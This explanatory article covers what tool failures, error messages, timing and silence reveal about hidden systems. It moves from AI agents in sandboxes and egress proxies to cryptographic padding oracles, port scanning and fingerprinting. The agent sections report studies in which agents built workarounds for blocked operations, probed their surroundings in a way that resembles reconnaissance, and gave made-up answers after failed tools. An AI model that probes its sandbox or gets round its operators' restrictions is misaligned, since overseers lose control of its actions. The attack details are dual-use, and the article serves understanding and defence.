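# How AI agents and attackers infer hidden infrastructure from tool failures and errors

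## What does a failed tool call reveal?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool is any function the agent may call, such as a shell that runs commands, a browser, a package installer or a database query. Tools often fail because files go missing, passwords expire, websites go down, or security rules block requests that would work on an ordinary laptop. The way a tool fails usually reveals something about the system behind it. An error message may include the name of a machine, a long wait may point to an overloaded server, and a refusal shows at least that some program rejected the request. Much of that system is hidden infrastructure, meaning machines, services, rules and graders (programs that score an agent's work) that nobody told the agent about.

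Security researchers have known since the 1990s that errors and delays can expose secrets and network layouts. AI agents are a new kind of observer because they encounter failures during ordinary work and can act on them within seconds. Operators usually restrict what agents can do, and these restrictions cause failures, so an agent that fails repeatedly may learn where its limits are.

### The agent loop and its layers

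Most agents run the same loop. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and arguments. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the call to a remote service or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach). The harness then adds the result to the conversation as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The model has no other view of the machine, so if the harness trims an error to the word "failed", the model gets no other details about the error.

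OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* assigns the agent loop, model calls, approvals and run records to the harness, and commands, files and packages to the sandbox. Separating the two lets developers keep logins, billing and audit logs away from the code the model runs. Putting both in one container is convenient for prototypes but gives up that separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that such a sandbox restrict the view of files, limit network access, and withhold credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. Engineers often force traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, through a proxy, a go-between server that forwards requests only to approved sites.

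| Layer | Job | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Runs the loop, passes on calls, returns results | Rejects a badly formed call, stops a call at its time limit, cuts a long result short |
| Sandbox | Runs commands and holds files | Lacks a software package, denies access to a file, runs out of memory |
| Egress proxy | Forwards permitted traffic | Turns down a site that is not on its list, cannot find a site's address, has too much traffic |
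| Remote service | Supplies the page, data or action | Rejects a password, has no such page, is down for repairs |

Not every call crosses all four layers. Reading a local file ends in the sandbox, while fetching a web page can involve every layer, and large websites have their own proxies in front of the server that holds the page. *The Proxy-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (Nottingham and Sikora, 2022), an internet standard for reporting proxy errors, notes that a proxy often writes the error itself when it gets no answer from the server behind it. The reply looks as if it came from the website, though the website may never have received the request.

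The developer's software determines what happens to an error between the harness and the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several frameworks that let developers intervene. The OpenAI Agents SDK uses a function that developers can configure to turn a tool crash into a message, and a plugin for Google's ADK retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance for the model. But the paper's October 2026 survey of documentation and source code found no inference engine (the software that runs the model) or gateway that rewrites or annotates failed results. So unless a developer intervenes, the model probably gets the error more or less as the failing layer produced it.

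The error text may not show whether a rule blocked the call or something broke. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under increasingly strict security policies, without telling the agents about the policies. An agent met each limit "only as a native runtime failure", meaning the ordinary error that the operating system or network produces. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 trials hit at least one block, most often on network traffic. The agent then has to work out from the errors alone whether what it wanted is missing, broken or forbidden.

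### Five kinds of failure signal

A failure signal is anything the caller can observe when a call fails: error text, a status or exit code, a delay, partial output, or silence.

Error text usually reveals the most, because its purpose is to help someone fix the fault. It can contain a file path, a software version, the name of the next machine in line or the rule that blocked the call. Nottingham and Sikora's format has a slot for the next machine's name and another for free-text details. They encourage proxies to supply as much information as possible, but also let operators remove entries to avoid leaking internal network details. These aims conflict because detail that helps an engineer fix a fault can also help a stranger map the network. The faults themselves mostly have ordinary causes. For example, the documentation for Agent Sandbox, a system for running agents in isolation on clusters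 of machines, lists missing software packages as a common reason why agent code fails.

A status or exit code is a number with an agreed meaning. Programs return exit code zero for success and some other number for failure. Web servers return three-digit codes: 401 when the caller has not logged in, 403 when the caller may not have the page, and 404 when the page does not exist or its owner prefers not to confirm that it does. So a code can disclose that a protected page exists, though an expired login or a typing mistake will produce the same codes. One code can also cover several kinds of failure. Nottingham and Sikora recommend 502 for a failed name lookup, a forbidden address, a missing route and a refused connection, so anyone who receives a bare 502 knows little more than roughly that a go-between had trouble with the next machine.

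A request that takes longer than similar requests may have gone through an extra check or started a long calculation. Engineers call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a system's behaviour rather than its intended output. A model can use these delays only if the harness reports times or the agent measures them with a tool. Most delays have ordinary causes. According to the Agent Sandbox documentation, when the creation of a new sandbox hangs, the cluster has usually run short of computing resources or used up its stock of ready-made sandboxes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after the server has begun or even finished the action but before the response gets back, so a timeout doesn't prove that nothing happened. If an agent mistakes such a timeout for a failed payment and sends the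 payment again, it pays twice.

Partial output shows how far a call got. A result that always ends at the same length suggests a size limit, and a listing with one folder missing may mark the edge of the agent's permissions. A dropped connection or a harness that trims long results to save space can leave similar gaps. Partial output often looks like success, and sometimes comes with HTTP 200, the status code for a successful request. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injected nine kinds of fault into agents' tools and graded the final answers. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs with a partial-success fault, which usually cut the data short, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the operating system denied permission.

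Silence is the hardest result to interpret. A missing reply may mean that a firewall (a filter on network traffic) deliberately discards requests, that no machine exists at the address, or that the reply got lost. Silence from a command may mean that it succeeded, since many commands print nothing on success. Silence usually turns into a timeout message once some layer's timer runs out, and the agent may think this message came from the remote machine when it was generated on the agent's own side.

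Some tool calls fail without any sign. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of trials when tools returned plausible but wrong values, compared with 91.3% when tools returned an explicit error. The 58.8% somewhat overstates the agents' ability to detect wrong values, because the same agents reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

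Retrying a failed call can help distinguish a temporary fault from a lasting one. Kaynar and colleagues divided their faults into transient ones, such as timeouts and a locked database, which had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, and persistent ones, such as denied permission, which never cleared. A failure that keeps recurring is therefore evidence of a rule or a missing resource rather than a temporary glitch. It is not proof, because some programs store a failure and keep returning it after someone has fixed the cause.

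How much one call can reveal, measured in bits of information, also depends on its distinguishable outcomes, the replies a caller can tell apart. Two outcomes can be enough to do harm if the caller can ask many times. For example, a system that replies differently to right and wrong guesses can serve as an oracle, revealing a secret through a series of yes-or-no answers.

### A web page that will not load

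Suppose a user asks an agent for a town library's opening hours. The agent runs in a sandbox that routes traffic through an egress proxy that nobody has told it about. It tries to fetch the library's page and fails.

A "name not found" error means that the lookup that turns a site's name into a numerical address failed. The most likely cause is a misspelt or outdated name. A broken lookup service would produce the same error, but for every site, so if the agent has recently fetched pages from other sites, the problem is probably the name.

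The error "proxy refused" reveals that there is a proxy in the agent's own environment. It suggests that a rule blocks the site and is hardly evidence about the website itself, which may be working perfectly. But the wording is ambiguous. Nottingham and Sikora's standard defines one error type for a request that the proxy rejects under its own policy and never forwards, and another for a connection that the next machine refuses. A loosely worded message could mean either of these, or that the proxy is restarting and accepting no connections.

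A 30-second timeout is vaguer still. The site may be slow, the proxy may be busy, or a filter may be discarding the traffic without a reply. The round number probably comes from a timer in the agent's own tools and has nothing to do with the library. (Kaynar and colleagues gave the shell tool in their experiment a limit of exactly 30 seconds.)

A made-up example shows how much the timeout should change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that the site is reachable but sometimes overloaded, so that one request in 20 times out, and 10% confident that a filter discards everything sent to the site. After one timeout, the weights are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for overload and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the filter, which raises the filter's probability to 0.1 / 0.145, or about 69%. A second timeout would raise it to about 98%, but only if the site's overloads are independent of one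 another. If overload means that the library's server crashes and stays down all afternoon, a second timeout that afternoon is certain under either explanation, and the probability should stay at 69%. An agent that treats ten quick retries as ten independent pieces of evidence will therefore become far too confident.

The agent has observed only that no page came within 30 seconds. "A filter blocks this site" is an inference, and it can be false even when the reasoning behind it is sound. The agent must then choose what to do. It could try once more, take the hours from a leaflet that the user has already uploaded, report that it could not open the page, or start probing, which means making calls to learn about its surroundings rather than to do the task directly. An agent can do damage by acting on a wrong inference, and it can also correctly infer that there is a filter without acting on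 that knowledge.

The harness logs the agent's observation (the tool result), and the next call shows its action, but its inference is recorded only if the model writes out its reasoning. An operator who logs only the calls has to guess why the agent made them.

### Attackers and agents as observers

Attackers look for weaknesses by choosing calls whose failures will disclose information and comparing the replies, and they can spend weeks on it. An agent is usually trying to finish someone's task, and a failure gets in the way. Attackers also often start outside the system, while an agent already has legitimate but limited access inside the sandbox. The two can overlap, because an attacker may operate an agent or use what security researchers call prompt injection, which is planting instructions in a page that the agent reads.

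From outside, ordinary debugging and reconnaissance can look the same. Someone repairing a broken connection and an intruder both want to know which machines answer and what the current account may do. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), a method from the research organisation MITRE, calls attack techniques "ambiguous" when their observable traces are not enough to establish intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Domain Account Discovery*, from the same project, gives the example of listing the accounts on a network, which attackers do and administrators also do for legitimate reasons, with some of the same commands. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, a government document on intruders who "live off the land" by using tools already present on a system, attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that many organisations have no baseline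 record of normal activity to compare against.

To remedy this, Feffer and colleagues propose looking at context: who is acting and with what privileges, what they ran, when, and where in the network. They also advise defenders to watch for several discovery techniques that converge on one user or machine, because a cluster suggests an intruder, while a single act does not. This approach works poorly for agents. An agent may work under its user's account and at any hour, so neither its identity nor its timing helps much to tell it from an intruder. An agent stuck on an error may well try several kinds of discovery in quick succession, which produces the same cluster an intruder would. However, the agent's operator can have evidence that someone watching network traffic lacks, namely the task and a transcript that includes the failure that set off the search.

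A failed tool call leaks the same information whatever the caller's motive. A machine name in an error message is exposed once anyone reads it, and it may stay in the agent's transcript, where others can find it. Motive does affect the response, because an operator wants to shut out an intruder, whereas a stuck agent may need only a clearer error message.

Experiments suggest that the overlap is common. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless errors such as missing files and rate limits, with no attacker involved. They found unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 64.9% of 2,000 runs and classed some of it as reconnaissance. Their categories depend largely on what the agent did and how far it strayed from the task, so the figure is not evidence that the agents had any goal beyond finishing the task. Davidovich and colleagues saw the same persistence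 in a milder form. On solvable tasks, agents stopped early in 2.7% of runs under the strictest policy, barely more than the 2.4% without restrictions. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks and traced almost all of the added cost to agents building workarounds for what was blocked, for instance by compiling a set of tools from source code.

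## How can a yes-or-no error expose a secret?

A caller can learn a long secret from an oracle in few replies by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Finding a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 takes at most 20 yes-or-no questions if each one halves the remaining candidates, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The oracle is usually just a system that receives messages, tries to process them and reports an error when it can't, but whether the error occurs depends on something secret.

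The best-understood oracles come from cryptography, where researchers have counted how many replies an attacker needs to read a message. Most well-known cases involve TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, or its predecessor SSL. They depend on padding, a minor detail of encryption.

### Why "bad padding" is an answer

Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size, often 16 bytes. (A byte is eight bits and has 256 possible values.) Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds filler, called padding, in an agreed format that shows the receiver where the message ends. In one common scheme, each padding byte gives the number of padding bytes, so a message that is three bytes short gets three bytes with the value 3. The receiver decrypts the text, checks the padding's format and removes it.

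The check fails if the ciphertext (the encrypted message) changed on the way, through a fault or tampering. A receiver that then replies "bad padding" discloses that the decrypted text does not end in the required form. This reply can expose part of the message, even though the format is public and the filler carries no meaning. With some ciphers, a change to the ciphertext has a predictable effect on the decrypted text, even for someone who can't read it. An attacker who intercepts a message and sends the receiver an altered copy therefore knows how the copy's decrypted text differs from the original's. Whether the copy passes the padding check depends on the original text, so the reply reveals something about that text, such as whether its last byte has a particular value.

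The server uses its key to decrypt every altered copy and reveals a little about each one. The attacker doesn't obtain the key or break the cipher.

### A million questions about an RSA message

Daniel Bleichenbacher published the first well-known attack of this kind in 1998. It targeted RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. In SSL 3.0, a browser could use RSA to send the server a random secret, from which both sides derived the keys for the rest of the session. Someone who recorded a session and later recovered this secret could read everything in it.

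PKCS #1, the padding standard for RSA, required a decrypted block to consist of a 0 byte, a 2 byte, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 0 byte, and then the message. As Bleichenbacher explained in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, an SSL server sent an alert and closed the connection if the format was wrong, but continued the handshake if it was right. An attacker could not finish the handshake without knowing the secret, but didn't need to, because the server had already revealed whether the format was right.

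RSA treats the block as one large number, and anyone can multiply the hidden number by a chosen factor without decrypting it. If the server accepts the result, the product must begin with the bytes 0 and 2. This places the product in a narrow, known range and rules out most candidates for the original number. A rejection rules out far fewer, and nearly all replies are rejections, because an altered block begins with those two bytes only about once in 65,536 tries (256 × 256).

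Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about 2²⁰ messages, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. In tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million, against an oracle he had written himself rather than a commercial server. This is a lot of traffic, but guessing the secret outright was hopeless because its 46 random bytes had 2³⁶⁸ possible values. A later analysis, from 2012, found that as few as 3,800 queries may be enough for a 1,024-bit key, according to *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023).

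Real servers differed in how much their errors revealed. Hal Finney tested three for Bleichenbacher and found that one checked only the padding format. Another also checked the message's length and version number, but sent different alerts for different faults, which still allowed the attack. Only the third made all the checks and revealed nothing through its alerts. Bleichenbacher noted that the SSL documentation did not clearly specify the error conditions and their alerts, so programmers had made their own choices.

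Bleichenbacher recommended a strong integrity check, which detects altered messages, preferably before decryption and otherwise immediately after it. He also recommended a newer padding scheme, designed so that nobody can construct a valid ciphertext without already knowing its contents. The designers of TLS instead kept the old padding and tried to hide the result of the padding check. A server that found bad padding was supposed to continue with a random secret, so that the handshake would fail later for another reason.

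The 1998 paper already described one way that hiding the result could fail. Suppose a server sends the same rejection for bad padding and for a bad digital signature, but checks the signature only if the padding is right. A slower rejection then shows that the padding was right.

### Guessing one byte at a time

In 2002, Serge Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described a similar weakness in encryption with a shared secret key. The weakness involves cipher block chaining (CBC), which combines each block of a message with the encrypted block before it. Changing a byte in one encrypted block predictably changes the byte in the same position of the next decrypted block, so an attacker can test guesses about a single byte.

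A byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes at most 256 guesses and about 128 on average. The attacker works through the block one byte at a time, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 guesses on average and at most 4,096. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a number with 39 digits.

The difference is so large because the oracle confirms each byte separately, so the guesses needed for each byte add up instead of multiplying. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries. The attack also needs far fewer guesses than Bleichenbacher's, mainly because a guess succeeds about once in 256 tries rather than less than once in 65,536.

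How far the attack worked in practice depended on what the receiver did after a failure. Vaudenay compared several protocols that used CBC:

| Protocol | Reaction to bad padding | Consequence for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WTLS, a variant of TLS for mobile phones | Sends an unencrypted warning and usually continues the session | Can keep asking about the same message |
| TLS 1.0 | Has one error for bad padding and another for a failed integrity check, and ends the session | Gets at most one wrong guess per session |
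| SSL 3.0 | Sends the same error for both faults | Must find some other difference between them |
| IPsec, which protects general network traffic | Discards the message silently and writes a log entry | May still learn something from the receiver's inactivity |

Vaudenay inferred the IPsec case but did not demonstrate an attack. If a valid message normally causes some visible activity, an attacker can treat the absence of that activity as the "no".

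AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* recounts how, in 2003, Vaudenay and three colleagues got past two protections that had made TLS look fairly safe. The first was that a wrong guess ended the session and destroyed its keys. However, some programs reconnect after a failure and send the same password again in the same place, so an attacker can spread the guesses over many sessions. The second was that TLS encrypted its error messages, so an outsider could not read which error had occurred. But OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, skipped the integrity check if the padding was bad, so its error message came sooner than when the padding was good, and the attacker could tell the two errors apart by their timing.

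In response, TLS 1.1 and 1.2 required the same error message for bad padding and a failed integrity check. They also called for running the integrity check even after finding bad padding, so that both failures would take essentially the same time.

### Identical messages at different times

Padding is supposed to show where a message ends, so if it is invalid, the server doesn't know how much text to include in the integrity check. The TLS standards recommended running the check as though the message had no padding. The server then checks slightly more text than it would after removing valid padding, which can take slightly longer. The standards acknowledged this timing difference but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

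Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, showed in 2013 that the timing difference was large enough to exploit. The integrity check uses a hash function, which condenses text into a short fingerprint in rounds of 64 bytes. The check takes four rounds for a text of up to 55 bytes and five for one of 56. With a message of the right length, two or more bytes of valid padding brought the text down to 55 bytes or fewer, while any other ending left 56 or 57. Skipping the fifth round made the server send its error message sooner, by less than a microsecond. The attack is called Lucky Thirteen because the check includes 13 bytes of header, which happen to put the boundary between four and five rounds where an attacker can use it.

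Recovering one 16-byte block from OpenSSL took about 2²³ (8.4 million) sessions, with the attacker on the same local network. The attacker had to guess two bytes correctly at once before the timing changed, which can take 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. Ordinary variation in network delays also hid the small timing difference, so the researchers repeated each measurement 2⁷ (128) times, which brings the total to 2¹⁶ × 2⁷ = 2²³.

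If the attacker knew that the text used only 64 different characters, as many web passwords and login cookies do, the number of sessions needed fell to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. If malicious code was also running in the victim's browser, AlFardan and Paterson estimated that the attack would need 2¹³ sessions, or about 8,200, for each byte of a cookie.

Making the messages identical and the times nearly equal had therefore increased what the basic attack required from about 2,000 guesses to about 8 million sessions, but it had not removed the oracle. On their page about the attack, AlFardan and Paterson wrote that in its existing form it posed no significant danger to ordinary TLS users, because an attacker had to be close to the server and generate a great many sessions. They considered it fully practical against DTLS, a relative of TLS for uses such as voice and gaming. DTLS can continue after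 an error, so an attacker can make many queries in one session and increase the timing difference.

The result also showed that real TLS software did not satisfy an assumption behind an earlier security proof. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues had correctly proved that the way TLS used CBC was secure if an attacker could not discover why a decryption had failed.

AlFardan and Paterson found that adding random delays is a surprisingly ineffective defense, because an attacker can average them out by taking more measurements. A better approach is to do the same amount of work whatever the padding looks like. Their version of this reduced a timing gap in OpenSSL from about 2.5 microseconds to about 0.32, which made the gap much harder to detect but did not eliminate it. OpenSSL's developers went further with a patch of around 500 lines, but in 2016 they disclosed that it had introduced another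 padding oracle.

The PolarSSL library avoided the attack in its default configuration partly because it sent no error alert after a failed decryption, even though the standard required one. Omitting the alert helps only if nothing else the attacker can see depends on the padding.

### The 1998 attack returns

The countermeasures for RSA became more complicated, and many products implemented them wrongly. Nineteen years after the original attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported in *The ROBOT Attack* that minor variations of it still worked on servers belonging to 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook and PayPal. RSA uses the same private-key operation for decrypting and signing, so the researchers could sign a test message with Facebook's key without obtaining the key.

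The original attack relied on differences between alerts. Böck and colleagues also looked for timeouts, reset connections and alerts that arrived twice. A server could therefore send the prescribed error message and still act as an oracle if the connection behaved differently from one failure to another. The researchers advised operators to switch off RSA encryption instead of repairing it. They expected this to cause little trouble, since only around 1% of connections at the internet company Cloudflare still used it.

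Hubert Kario of Red Hat then showed with the Marvin attack that timing alone was enough. One target was M2Crypto, a library that lets Python programs use OpenSSL. When OpenSSL reported bad padding, M2Crypto raised a Python error. This took different steps from returning a decrypted message, which created a difference of about 0.6 microseconds in an operation that took about 155. Kario decrypted a message with 163,000 queries in about nine hours on an ordinary laptop. A second Python library had a larger gap, about 7.5 microseconds, and the same attack took a little under four hours.

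These were tests on software running locally, and attacking a web server is harder. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* estimates that each decryption would take at least tens of thousands of connections. In the worst case, with the attacker connected to the same network switch as the victim, it estimates that the attack would take a few days against a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and a couple of hours against NSS, the library used in Firefox.

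A leak could come from code outside the encryption itself. A colleague of Kario's traced a timing leak in GnuTLS, another TLS library, to a function that wrote debugging messages to a log. When Kario tested a version without that logging, he found no timing difference over 34 million connections for each type of test message.

For software that must keep the old padding, Kario's main remedy is for the library to return a random-looking message instead of an error. The library computes this message from the ciphertext and the private key. The calling program continues as if decryption had succeeded, and the exchange fails later because the two sides have different secrets. In NSS, this cut the timing gap from around 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. The remaining gap probably came from the library's arithmetic, which handles numbers with leading zeros slightly faster.

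Red Hat nevertheless recommends abandoning the old padding, after 25 years of attempts to patch it. In November, *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (García Escartín, 2026) reported that exploitable oracles of this type still appear periodically, even though automated checks have found many of them.

### Oracles that are sometimes wrong

An oracle can be useful even if its answers are unreliable. In the RSA attack, the attacker wants to know whether a hidden block begins with 0 and 2, but most servers also check the rest of the padding. García Escartín calculates that, with a 1,024-bit key, only about 36% of the blocks that begin with 0 and 2 pass the full check. Such a server therefore returns a "no" for almost two-thirds of the blocks that do begin with 0 and 2.

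This slows the attacker down without stopping the attack. A "yes" is still conclusive, because no block with the wrong opening bytes can pass. After a "no", the attacker can ask the same question with a different altered message. If the answers are independent, the probability of ten wrong rejections in a row is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. In Lucky Thirteen, neither answer was conclusive because network delays could hide a fast server response, so the attack repeated each measurement 128 times. Noise protects a secret only if the attacker can't repeat the question enough times.

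### Rejecting altered messages first

All these attacks require the server to decrypt text that the attacker has altered and then respond based on the result. Vaudenay considered several changes to the encryption that kept this sequence, such as moving the padding to the front of the message or encrypting everything twice. Neither was a satisfactory fix, and a similar attack broke double encryption.

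Authenticated encryption prevents this attack. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message and sends both. Someone without the key has only a negligible chance of producing the right tag for an altered message. The receiver checks the tag before examining the padding or anything else inside, and rejects the message if the tag doesn't match.

TLS had an integrity tag but applied it in the wrong order. The sender computed the tag, added padding, then encrypted the result. The tag did not cover the padding, and the receiver had to decrypt the message and interpret the padding before it could find the tag. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) notes that, for this reason, authentication should always come after encryption. The receiver can then check the tag against the ciphertext without decrypting anything.

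With the right order, an attacker can still send altered messages and receive errors, but each error means only that someone altered the message, which the attacker already knew. The error no longer depends on the hidden text, so the attacker learns nothing even from a million attempts. Programmers also don't have to make dozens of later steps take equal time for bad messages, because these messages never reach those steps. They still have to write the tag check carefully, and AlFardan and Paterson warned that authenticated encryption could have implementation errors of its own.

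The order of checks matters outside cryptography too. If a file service looks for a requested file before checking whether the caller may read it, an outsider can discover which private files exist, because the service replies "permission denied" for those files and "not found" for names that don't exist. If the service first checks the caller's permission for the whole folder, it gives the same refusal in both cases, and search time doesn't affect how quickly it replies.

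RSA needs a different solution, because the browser and server don't yet share a key to compute a tag with. The newer padding that Bleichenbacher recommended makes valid forgeries infeasible, but it can also leak. In 2001 James Manger showed that if an implementation reveals whether the first decrypted byte is zero, an attacker may need only about one query per bit of the key, or around 1,000 for a 1,024-bit key, far fewer than in the 1998 attack on the old padding. Web browsers and servers have mostly avoided the problem by agreeing on keys through Diffie-Hellman, in which neither side sends an encrypted secret.

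Researchers recommended these remedies long before most websites adopted them. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) argued for authenticated encryption in the same year as Vaudenay's paper. TLS 1.2 offered it from 2008, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of about 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. TLS 1.3 removed both CBC encryption and RSA key exchange in 2018, 20 years after Bleichenbacher's attack.

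## How do errors and silence identify machines behind a firewall?

The attackers in the previous section already knew which server to probe. On an unfamiliar network, an outsider first has to find out which machines exist and what software they run. Failed connections reveal much of this. A firewall can block the connections, but an outsider can often detect the blocking and sometimes work out what the firewall protects.

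### Accepted, refused or unanswered

To reach a service on another machine, a program needs the machine's address and a port number, which identifies the service. Port numbers run up to 65,535, and most kinds of service have a usual one, so an open port suggests what is running there. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which two machines exchange short messages to set up a connection before sending data. An attempt to connect usually ends in one of three ways.

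| Outcome | Usual explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The machine exists and a program is listening on that port | A proxy or firewall answered in the machine's place |
| Refused | The machine exists, but no program is listening on that port | A firewall rejected the attempt and imitated an ordinary refusal |
| No answer | A firewall discarded the attempt | No machine has that address, the machine is off, or the network lost the message |

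An ordinary refusal confirms that a working machine is at that address and that the caller's traffic can reach it. If the machine refuses connections on most ports but never answers on three others, a firewall is probably filtering those three, perhaps because they belong to services that outsiders should not reach.

Intermediaries such as proxies can make these outcomes misleading. Some internet providers route their customers' web traffic through a proxy that the customers can't see. If the proxy accepts every connection on the usual web port, a customer who scans a range of addresses will see that port as open on all of them, even if the machines there don't accept connections on it. An agent behind an egress proxy can likewise mistake closed ports for open ones.

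Silence means something different in UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without setting up a connection. A machine normally answers a UDP message to a closed port with a "port unreachable" error, but a program on an open port may ignore a message it doesn't understand. Silence can therefore mean either that the port is open or that a firewall discarded the message or the error. A firewall that blocks all such errors makes every port look open. Many machines also limit how many of these errors they send per second, so someone who checks ports too quickly will mistake closed ports for open ones.

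Port scanning means checking many ports. Administrators do it to list the machines on their own networks, and most scans are not attacks. Courts have ruled differently on scanning other people's networks. In 2000 a US judge ruled that a contractor's scan of a web server had not damaged the network, and in 2004 an Israeli court acquitted a man who had scanned the website of the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. But in 2003 Finland's Supreme Court convicted a young man of attempted break-in for scanning a bank's network. Such cases usually depend on what the person intended.

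### Rejecting or dropping traffic

A firewall can reject the traffic it blocks, which means sending back a refusal, or drop it, which means discarding it without a reply. Administrators have argued for decades about which it should do.

Supporters of dropping point out that a refusal confirms that something is there. Dropping also slows scanners. Suppose a refusal takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, and a scanning program waits one second before giving up on a port. Checking 1,000 ports one after another takes 20 seconds if the firewall rejects the attempts and almost 17 minutes if it drops them. But a program that checks 100 ports at a time needs only about 10 seconds even when the firewall drops everything, so the delay mainly hinders crude tools. A better argument for dropping is that attackers can forge the return address on their messages, so the firewall's refusals may go to an innocent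 third party.

People who favor rejecting connections are mostly thinking of legitimate users. Someone who mistypes a port number gets an immediate error if the firewall rejects the connection, but may wait half a minute if the firewall silently drops it. An administrator looking for a fault can't easily tell a dropped message from a broken cable.

A machine may also be detectable when a firewall silently drops traffic to it. If an address is unused, a router near the destination often returns a "host unreachable" error. If empty addresses on a network produce this error but one address produces no response, that address is more likely to be filtered than empty. A machine that hosts a public website also can't hide by dropping traffic to its other ports.

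Rejecting a connection can reveal less about the firewall's rules than silently dropping it. If the firewall refuses connections to blocked ports with exactly the message that the machine sends for unused ones, a caller sees two possible outcomes instead of three and can't tell a protected service from a missing one. A firewall can also send a standard error meaning that an administrator has prohibited the traffic. This reply is the most useful to an honest caller, but it also discloses the rule to everyone else.

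Many administrators compromise by rejecting traffic from inside their organisation and dropping traffic from the internet. Dropping makes most sense for a machine that offers no services to outsiders. For a public server, it conceals little and makes faults harder to diagnose. Rejecting and dropping block the same connections, so a service that is safe only while nobody knows about it needs more protection than dropping provides.

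### How small differences identify software

The form of a machine's reply can show which operating system it runs. The TCP standard leaves some details to software developers, such as how much data a machine will accept before it has to acknowledge any, and how many routers a message may pass through before the network discards it. The defaults differ between operating systems and between versions of the same system. Together these choices form a signature, and using it to identify software is called fingerprinting.

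One common TCP/IP signature contains 67 bits. The initial packet size, the window size (the amount of data a machine will accept at once) and the maximum segment size take 16 bits each. The time to live, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through, and the scaling factor for the window take eight bits each. Three yes-or-no settings take one bit each.

Sixty-seven bits allow about 148 quintillion combinations, but most never occur. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 operating system versions apart if each version has its own combination, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In practice, the time to live and the window size are often enough to identify the operating system. The signature usually identifies a kind of software rather than an individual machine, since two computers with the same system and settings produce the same values.

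The time to live also gives a rough idea of distance. Each router reduces it by one, and most systems start from one of a few common values, such as 64 or 128. If a message arrives with a value of 57, it probably started at 64 and passed through seven routers. A refusal also carries a time to live, so distance can be estimated even for a machine that refuses every connection.

Observers can collect signatures actively or passively. Nmap, a widely used scanning program, does so actively. It sends specially made messages and compares the replies with a database. Its user can choose messages that different systems are known to answer differently, including malformed ones that ordinary software would never send. But the target may log these messages, and security software may raise an alarm.

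Passive fingerprinting identifies machines from existing traffic. In 2000 Michał Zalewski announced p0f, a program that compares details of passing messages with a list of known signatures. It can estimate how far away a machine is and how long it has been running, and it can detect signs that several machines share one address or that a proxy is relaying the traffic. The observed machine receives no extra messages, so it has nothing unusual to log. But the observer has to be somewhere the traffic is visible and wait for some to arrive. A website's operator can see the traffic from every visitor to the site, including an agent whose requests leave a sandbox through a proxy.

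Administrators can make fingerprinting harder by blocking unnecessary replies or by using software that rewrites the revealing details. Both measures can mislead an observer, and so can a user's changes to the default settings. But hiding which operating system a machine runs does not fix the system's flaws, and an attacker can still try an attack without knowing whether it suits the target. Researchers have since applied fingerprinting to language models, identifying them from details of their replies.

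### What applications disclose when they fail

Applications often disclose more than operating systems do, because programmers write many error messages for their own use. When a program crashes, it may print a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time so that a programmer can find the fault. If a website shows the trace to visitors, they may learn the names of internal files, the libraries the program uses, and the name of the database behind it. Many servers also put their software's name and version number on error pages, and anyone can look up that version's published flaws.

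MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists this problem as CWE-209, "Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information". To fix it, developers usually write the details to a private log and show the visitor a short message with a reference number, which support staff can use to find the log entry. The US standards agency NIST has a rule on error messages with a similar aim.

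A program can also leak information when none of its messages contains anything sensitive. Suppose a clinic's website replies "no such user" to an unknown e-mail address and "wrong password" to a known one. The difference between the replies shows who has an account. Someone with a list of 10,000 addresses could discover which 200 belong to patients. This violates the patients' privacy and lets an attacker try to guess passwords for only those 200 addresses.

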